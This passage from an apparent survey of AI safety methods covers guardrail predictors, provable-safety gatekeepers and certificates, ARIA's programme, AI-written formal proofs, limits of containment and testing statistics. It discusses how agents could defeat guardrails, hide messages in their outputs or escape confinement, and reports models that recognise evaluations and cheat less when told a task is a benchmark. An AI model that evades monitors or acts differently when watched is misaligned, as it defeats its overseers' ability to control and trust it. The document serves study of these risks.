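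R could be much larger if the errors had a common cause. A predictor that consistently overlooked slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that blind spot, R would be at least 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be so rare if training barely penalises the errors that matter. Researchers could refute a small estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none would not prove R was small.

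### Risks outside the guarantee

The theorem covers only goals that the predictor might develop by accident. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, harm from a single honest mistake, attackers who craft misleading questions, deliberately biased training data, or interactions between several predictors. It also doesn't establish that the data is good enough for even an ideal predictor to recognise the relevant dangers.

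Bengio and colleagues also only partly solve the problem of getting a system to report everything it knows. The predictor must state its reasons in ordinary language, but it could have internal knowledge that it can't express that way. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to produce coordinated errors, so the question again depends on C and R.

The guardrail also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is safe, which may be false once people depend on the system. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues ask designers to supply a conservative default action, but this brings back the problem of finding a safe mentor.

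### Do people want agents instead?

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety case, presents Scientist AI as a way to monitor other companies' AI systems and as a research tool that proposes hypotheses. With the announcement, LawZero published a mathematical framework and proposals for experiments, but not a trained predictor. The paper specifies what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm. According to LawZero, extensions that can act as agents are a subject of current research.

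One objection is that a system that only predicts would lose out to agents, because useful AI systems must run experiments, search for information and adapt to what they find. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can act even if the predictor doesn't. Ordinary code can call search engines and other tools, or the predictor can serve as a guardrail around an untrusted agent. The predictor can use tools to answer a question more accurately, as long as training never rewards it for the effects of using them.

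This reply shows how a Scientist AI could be useful, but the safety theorem does not cover the agent built around it. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem in 2024. If a guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 dangerous actions, it will almost certainly block a single attempt, but an agent that makes 20,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of getting at least one through. A guardrail needs a much lower error rate when it checks a system that can learn to defeat it.

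Another objection is that Scientist AI will arrive too late, since companies already sell agents. Developers could at least keep those agents and add the predictor as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the predictor could use the same kinds of network, data and computing power as an ordinary language model without losing the ability to predict text. But they don't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to convert the data and train a new system. Adapting an existing model would be quicker, and they suggest it as an experiment. Such a model would already have learned to imitate people, though, which is one of the sources of hidden goals that the design is meant to remove.

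## Proofs of safety against a model of the world

Scientist AI's guardrail relies on a trained network's estimate of the chance of harm, and the case for trusting that network depends on quantities that nobody can calculate. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems come with a guarantee that outsiders can check. They call the methods that produce such guarantees "guaranteed safe AI". These include formal proofs, and also estimates like Bengio's if the estimates converge on the right answer as computing power grows.

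### World model, specification and verifier

Every method in the family has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification plays the same role as in the reservoir example. The verifier checks whether the system, or a single output, meets the specification according to the world model. If it does, the verifier produces a certificate, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

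Without a world model, engineers can prove things only about a system's outputs. They could prove that the controller of a chemical plant never opens a valve more than halfway, but whether that limit is safe depends on the plant's chemistry. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that ranks driving rules by priority, and a world model that covers the car's own parts, other road users, the road and the weather. In situations the model doesn't cover, a simpler backup system would follow a smaller core set of rules.

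They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended.

| Part | A weak version | A middling version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
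| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | Level 1: human judges rate the system by intuition | Level 4: a logical formula that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Level 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | Level 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

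Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how much of the space of possibilities the search has covered when it stops. Level 10, a formal proof, is more than a strong guarantee needs. People don't have to read the proof if they understand the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much looser one of the society around it.

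### The gatekeeper

Under this scheme the AI system never acts on the world directly, because the verifier works as a gatekeeper:

1. The AI system proposes an output, such as a program or a plan for running a power grid.
2. The verifier checks whether the output meets the specification in the world model.
3. If the output passes, it goes into use for a limited time. If it fails, a trusted backup system stays in charge.
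4. A monitor compares events with the world model's predictions. If they diverge, the backup takes over.

The AI system can be as opaque as any large neural network, because the verifier checks only its output. The verifier also does not have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, which no general method can do, because it can reject any output that comes without a proof.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, describes a design that makes the verifier's job even easier. The verifier checks only that, over the next two steps or so, the AI controller will leave the system in a state from which the backup could recover. Engineers then need a proof about a short period, repeated as the system runs, instead of a proof about the whole future. The design depends on the backup being able to recover the system, which it can't do if the harm is irreparable.

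An AI system could also use its outputs to influence people, for instance by hiding a message in its choice among many acceptable plans. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, so Ammann would also accept a weaker rule that limits how much choice the system has.

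### The stronger claim of Tegmark and Omohundro

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. A superintelligence may find flaws that human testers missed, but a proof that no such flaws exist would hold however clever the superintelligence was.

On this reasoning, the proof must cover everything the opponent could exploit, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that reach down to the physics of the hardware. Attackers have already broken formally verified systems by exploiting the chips underneath, for instance by reading one row of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring rows flip. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, prove from physics that each meets its specification or reveals tampering, and combine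 them into larger systems. They would also replace neural networks with ordinary verified programs where possible, sometimes by extracting the algorithm a network has learned.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, make a weaker claim. They want a portfolio of methods with different strengths, and accept that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee. They also list modest uses that would help even if the more ambitious ones fail, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

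### How one certificate works

Some certificates bound the chance of catastrophe for ever, without simulating the future. Take a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system, and suppose that it meets three conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every state in the harm set.
3. Whatever state the system is in, the average value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

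The chance that the system ever enters the harm set is then no greater than the starting value of B. Suppose the system is run a large number of times, and each run is frozen if it enters the harm set. The average of B over all the runs can never rise above its starting value. B is at least 1 in every frozen run and never below 0 in any run, so the share of frozen runs cannot exceed the starting value, however long the others continue. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and engineers call functions like B barrier functions.

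Suppose a system has a safety margin of 10. At each step the margin goes up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one with probability 0.4, and harm occurs if it reaches zero. Let B be (2/3) raised to the power of the margin m. This function is never negative, and it equals 1 when the margin is zero. Its average value at the next step is

> 0.6 × (2/3)^(m+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(m−1) = (2/3)^m × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^m,

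which is exactly its present value. The chance of harm over the system's whole lifetime is therefore at most (2/3)^10, or 1.7%.

Protecting a civilisation calls for a bound with no time limit. The bound here holds indefinitely because the margin tends to grow, so the danger per step shrinks fast enough for the total to stay finite. Most real reserves, however, have a ceiling. If the margin could never exceed 20, the average of B would rise by about 0.00006 at each step that began at the ceiling, and the bound would become 1.7% plus 0.006% for every step. It would reach about 8% after 1,000 steps and be useless after about 16,000, when it would reach 100%. A better proof could not remove the time limit, because a margin with a ceiling and a constant chance of falling is certain to reach zero eventually.

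Anyone can check the line of arithmetic above, but finding a suitable B for a power grid is much harder. When nobody can write a certificate by hand, engineers can train a neural network to serve as one, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme. Checking a certificate is far easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI system can search for it while a small trusted program checks the result.

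### When the model is wrong

The 1.7% bound depends on the odds of 0.6 to 0.4. If the true odds are 0.55 to 0.45, the lifetime risk is about 13%. The proof contains no error, but the third condition fails in the real system, where the average of B rises by about 4% at each step.

| True chance of an upward step | Lifetime risk from a margin of 10 | Starting margin needed for a risk of at most 1.7% |
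|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.7% | 10 |
| 0.58 | 4% | 13 |
| 0.55 | 13% | 21 |
| 0.52 | 45% | 51 |
| 0.50 | 100% | None |

Engineers who are unsure of the odds can build that uncertainty into the model. If they trust only that the chance of an upward step is always at least 0.55, they can use (9/11)^m as their certificate. The bound is then 13%, and it holds even if the odds vary from step to step within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would contain a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof would have to hold for all of them.

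The model might also be wrong in ways that no range of probabilities covers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for this case. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% a day, this lower bound is 97% for a month, 69% for a year and 3% for a decade. The rule favours short deployments with frequent renewal, but somebody has to estimate ε, because no proof supplies it.

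Monitoring gives limited protection. Telling odds of 0.55 from odds of 0.6 with 95% reliability takes about 1,000 steps, and by then the margin has almost always either reached zero or grown so large that the danger is over. A monitor protects against errors that show up before the damage does, but it does little against a system that behaves as the model predicts until it takes an irreversible step.

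### Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann

The dispute over the whole approach centres on the gap between model and world. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, points to what formal proofs have achieved in engineering so far. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered faults in the program but not the physical landing or defects in the computer's circuits. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk in place. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

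Dickson thinks the most important threats are harder to model than a landing on Mars, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expects AI to speed up the proofs long before it solves the modelling, and doubts that help with modelling would arrive in time.

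Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part framework only shifts the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Proofs about the AI system itself are not a workable alternative, because even a small model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

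Ammann replies that a model has to be sound, which is a much weaker requirement than being precise. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is sound if the temperature stays below 50, even though the model can't predict the exact value. One could show that a virus will not infect people without simulating a body. It would be enough to compare each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because the test is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

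This answers the objection about the 36 trillion cells, but it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson had also mentioned inserting DNA into human cells by gene editing, and that DNA doesn't need to be able to enter a cell unaided. The disagreement comes partly from the framework's wording. Dalrymple and colleagues propose synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens", which is feasible with a good list. Elsewhere they propose a system that bounds the risk of harmful uses for any sequence, which is much closer to what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds attack.

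It is hard to build a model of people that is both sound and useful. If the model allows everything a person might do after talking with a persuasive machine, almost any conversation could lead to disaster, so the verifier would have to reject almost all of them. If the model allows less, it may leave out a reaction that leads to disaster. Ammann accepts much of this, and considers the approach a poor fit for making chatbots safe and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains.

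Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to doubts about modelling. They argue that the AI systems people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only in a world predictable enough to model. The argument has some force, but a verifier's model has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs only one that does. The verifier's understanding also has to be open to inspection, whereas the attacker's can stay inside a neural network.

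Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications add up, and that securing power, water and communications would leave a hostile AI system with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. On this view, verification mainly protects potential victims. Hatfield-Dodds would also welcome the verified tools but doesn't expect them to replace general AI, because machine learning will outperform explicit software at many tasks and a simple loop turns any tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them.

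Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let rival companies or countries rely on each other's systems, much as inspections support nuclear treaties. Dickson's remaining objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine is the one the proof covers, and the user of an online chatbot can't see the machine at all. Ammann suggests addressing this with cryptographic methods and tamper-proof hardware.

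Part of that answer now exists. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that proves which language model produced a given reply. In a test on a model with 400 billion parameters, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing the reply with its proof required about 72 times as much computing per processor as ordinary use. The proof lets users identify the model, which Dickson thought they could not do, but it does not show whether the model is safe.

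### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. Under the original thesis of early 2024, researchers would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

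The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, the machine learning needed to use them, and applications in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. The machine-learning strand was to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop, and that the programme would probably have funded none of the applicants.

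ARIA next changed the applications strand, dropping a planned round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and turning to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than open access through a chat window, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but developers had since done so. Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

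The revised thesis of May 2026 moved the £18 million into the tools. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and gave the programme the new aim of making society more resilient. Teams of AI agents would write software and prove it correct, starting with systems that protect critical infrastructure. A leading candidate was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they once sent over private wires. The model for this work is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attack by professional hackers, including on a crewed helicopter.

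The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mostly groundwork. In the project that ARIA highlights, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and are testing applications with industrial partners. In early December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis for verified security software. Teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would attack what they built. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call.

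The change of course kept the mathematics but dropped, for now, the pursuit of universal adoption. That adoption was the political condition that made the mathematics relevant to existential risk, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems it is used to control. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged that technical solutions are not enough unless everyone adopts them, and the 2024 thesis was a plan to win that adoption by example.

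### What AI has done for verified software

The bet on software has turned out better. Formal verification used to take so much labour that few projects attempted it. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives figures of twenty years for seL4, the small operating-system core that HACMS used, and six for CompCert, a verified compiler. These are best read as person-years. AI agents have cut the labour sharply. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that agents wrote and proved correct, reports a 20- to 40-fold drop in the cost of this kind of assurance.

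Three projects from the autumn of 2026 show the new scale of software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified code from the messaging service Signal at the level of the instructions the processor runs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching.

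| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | 180 million |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Signal's key exchange and messaging for one-to-one conversations | 6.5 million |
| *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* | The xv6 kernel on RISC-V processors | 1.6 million |

The total for the libraries comes from Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the Signal project took four weeks, for work that would once have taken teams of experts years. To check that the method could tell good code from bad, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the agents proved each faulty version insecure. Google has not disclosed the project's cost, and earlier verification work on Signal's code made the task easier,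 as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports.

Agents still fail often when they have to build a whole verified program. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, 82 of 344 runs succeeded completely. Agents tended to settle on a program early and then struggle to prove it correct until time ran out. They might have done better to rewrite the program in a form that was easier to verify.

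All these proofs are relative to a model, like the proof about the safety margin. The library proofs show that a program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a simulated processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program can meet that specification and still give the wrong answer. The Signal proofs cover only a test program built around part of the Signal library's code, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

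Software has an advantage over biology here because people designed the processor and wrote down what each instruction does. The model of the world is therefore nearly complete by construction, and most of the remaining risk is in the specification. The 6.5 million lines about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of definitions that nobody can prove correct, since they state what "secure" and "processor" mean. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need about 130 hours to read them. That is feasible but slow, and AI has not made it much easier. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that generative AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, some defects got past the prover, and only ordinary tests, trials with other software or human readers of the specification caught them.

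People must also trust the program that checks the proofs. In August 2026 the developers of Lean, the language of the Signal proofs, published accounts of errors in its checker after AI agents had become very effective at finding such flaws. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision and proved that whatever this checker accepts is consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. Bugs in the compiler could still let an error through, so a second version in another programming language guards against those.

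The most direct use of this progress in controlling advanced AI is in the software that surrounds a model: the sandbox that confines it, the permissions that limit it and the switch that stops it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty experts ranked provable barriers against actions such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers ninth in importance. Verified software would stop a model from escaping through programming errors, which capable models now find easily. The model could still persuade someone outside to act for it, as the robot in the chalk circle did, because the proof covers only the software.

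## What proofs and tests can establish before deployment

Software verification works on a particular program that somebody has prepared for proof. Before people release an advanced AI system, or run code it has written, they would like a method that can judge any program. It is mathematically impossible for such a method to be perfect, and there are statistical limits on what people can learn from tests.

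### Why no checker can judge every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that nobody can write a procedure that decides, for every program, whether running it will harm people. They built on Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Their argument has four steps:

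1. Suppose a checker could read any program and report correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T that only calculates and has no effect on the outside world. Write a second program that runs T and, once T has stopped, does something harmful.
3. The second program is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the second program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

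The second program tries to solve a puzzle and does harm if it succeeds, so it is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a concrete case. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when the paper was written, is that no such number exists. Computers have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any practical test. Certifying that it will never open the safe would mean proving the conjecture.

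Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that must back every verdict with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what it allows and another for what it forbids, and applies one of three requirements.

| Requirement | Can finite evidence expose every violation? | Can finite evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
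| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program ever performs the forbidden action, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it happen. But not having seen the action so far does not rule it out at the next step. Leaks are harder to establish. If the program publishes a line when it holds one secret and has published nothing yet when it holds another, an observer cannot tell whether the second run has stopped or is just slow. The third requirement covers infinitely many requests, and an observer can see answers to only some of them.

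Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, a safe program that the rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. The rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure.

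A time limit makes all three questions answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the allowed time and see what happens, but it does not make the answers quick. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts, so any verdict on it that arrives well before the time runs out is wrong. Limiting memory doesn't guarantee quick answers either. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a checker that is always right may need about that many steps.

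### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that can compute anything a computer can and modify themselves without limit. If such a system runs on one fixed, finite machine, people can in principle check it, though the check may take impractically long. But a guarantee that covers whatever the system might become must hold on every finite machine, and no procedure can eventually confirm every true guarantee of that kind.

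Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no procedure can tell, for every system known to be safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Adding an AI supervisor would not solve the problem, since any supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own auditor.

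These theorems concern methods that must work for every system. Designers could instead let one system adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety, checked by a fixed program that the system cannot alter. The system could then keep changing and still meet its specification, but it would have to reject some safe changes because nobody could prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof requirements among the unavoidable sacrifices of containment, so the practical question is how much people would lose by imposing them.

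### A limit that proves less than it seems to

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit on verification in the amount of information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can.

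Hasan proves that a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "this case complies with the policy and its complexity is greater than n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs for one of such a statement and print the case. The program would be a description of the case much shorter than n, but the case's complexity is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

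Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given complexity. The conclusion does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a case complies without proving anything about its complexity. For example, if the policy is that a car's commanded speed must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, the verifier only has to check that speed, however complex the camera image that came with it. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but some of those proofs could not exist if the conclusion were true.

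### Admitting only programs that people can prove safe

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2021) points out that engineers do not need to judge arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can write a particular program so that they can reason about what it will do, and refuse to run programs they cannot reason about.

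Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world, because people will want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, so they consider it unusable at that scale. CSER answers that builders could design even a very capable system so that it does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

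CSER is right about the mathematics. The cost of the restriction depends on how many useful programs it excludes, and Pérez-Acle's admission theorem gives a precise form to this question. Some programs are harmful, and the gatekeeper must refuse them. Some are essential, and it must admit them. It may treat the rest as it likes. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet these demands exactly when there is a set of programs that

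- includes every essential program,
- includes no harmful program, and
- has a membership test that a machine can always complete.

Existing systems use such sets. A verifier in the Linux operating system, for example, allows extensions to the system's core only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones too.

Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines simple safety rules reject, using toy machines small enough to classify completely. The simplest safe rule admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden action. It admitted 72% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47% of those with five. For a similar rule about secrets, which admits only machines that publish nothing, the share fell from 35% to 11%. More careful methods did much better. They reached a verdict on safety for 98% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and every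 verdict was correct.

Another simulation tested a gatekeeper that runs each program for a fixed number of steps. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. No test of 128 steps or more missed any. However, each of seven gatekeepers designed to reach a verdict without using the full time limit was wrong every time about the program written against it.

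A capable AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper would be more like an adversarial program than a random one. Adversarial programs can defeat only a gatekeeper that guesses when it has no proof. A gatekeeper that refuses everything it cannot prove safe loses nothing of value by refusing them. The impossibility results therefore limit how useful a sound gatekeeper can be, but not how safe it can be.

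Pérez-Acle also suggests writing requirements in terms of something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can establish that it did so. Many requirements for AI systems do not fit this form. A prohibition such as "never disable the off switch" requires either a restricted set of programs or a mechanism that blocks the action as it happens. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, Pérez-Acle treats harm as a single labelled operation, but for a real system, a world model would be needed to identify which operations are harmful.

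### What a run of successful tests shows

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do, so developers rely mainly on tests. If a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
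|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in ten million | 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Price suggests a limit for AI of one in ten million, based on commercial aviation. A developer would need 30 million realistic tests to support that limit, and would have to repeat them after any change that might affect the system's behaviour.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), in discussing when to let an AI agent act without approval, explains how test results can be misread. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The chance that the eleventh action fails is a different figure, one in twelve if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the outset. If people reviewed each action during the trial, the record shows how often the agent fails under review, not how often it would fail alone.

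Engineers met the same problem in safety-critical software long ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, since it means about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only one half. Engineers would therefore need to test a program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have even odds that it would run for another billion without one.

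Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, also gives only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same reasoning from ignorance gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. Greater confidence requires strong beliefs held before testing, which engineers would have to justify separately.

Computers have become much faster, and developers can now run a great many simulated tests at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that once engineers can run enough tests, their confidence depends on whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

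### Tests that can tell dangerous systems from safe ones

The number of tests matters less if each one is more informative. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far test results should shift the odds between two hypotheses about a model's rate of harmful outputs, where one rate is half the other. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, getting no harmful output on any of the prompts cuts the odds of that rate by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the same result cuts the odds by only about a quarter, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the odds hardly change. Even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output would not halve the odds if the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000.

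A better method of attack can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a method would draw harmful behaviour out of a dangerous system 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one attempt fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. With an ordinary set of prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. A method that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system gives testers no evidence about which kind they have.

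Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To use the calculation on an advanced system, testers would need to know how often their method detects dangerous systems, and for loss of control they have no such systems to try it on.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses failures that nobody thought to look for. Developers run the system on random inputs, record the failures, and calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal one they have not yet seen. They can stop testing once the bound falls below a threshold they chose beforehand. The method controls the probability of stopping too early. In its simplest form, it assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the bound does not cover situations that arise only after release.

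### Systems that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a system behaves the same way after deployment as it does in tests. Current models often recognise tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that if a model adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks a test is for, the company may overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave.

OpenAI's researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use. In the test, models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that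 it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it often cheated on, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

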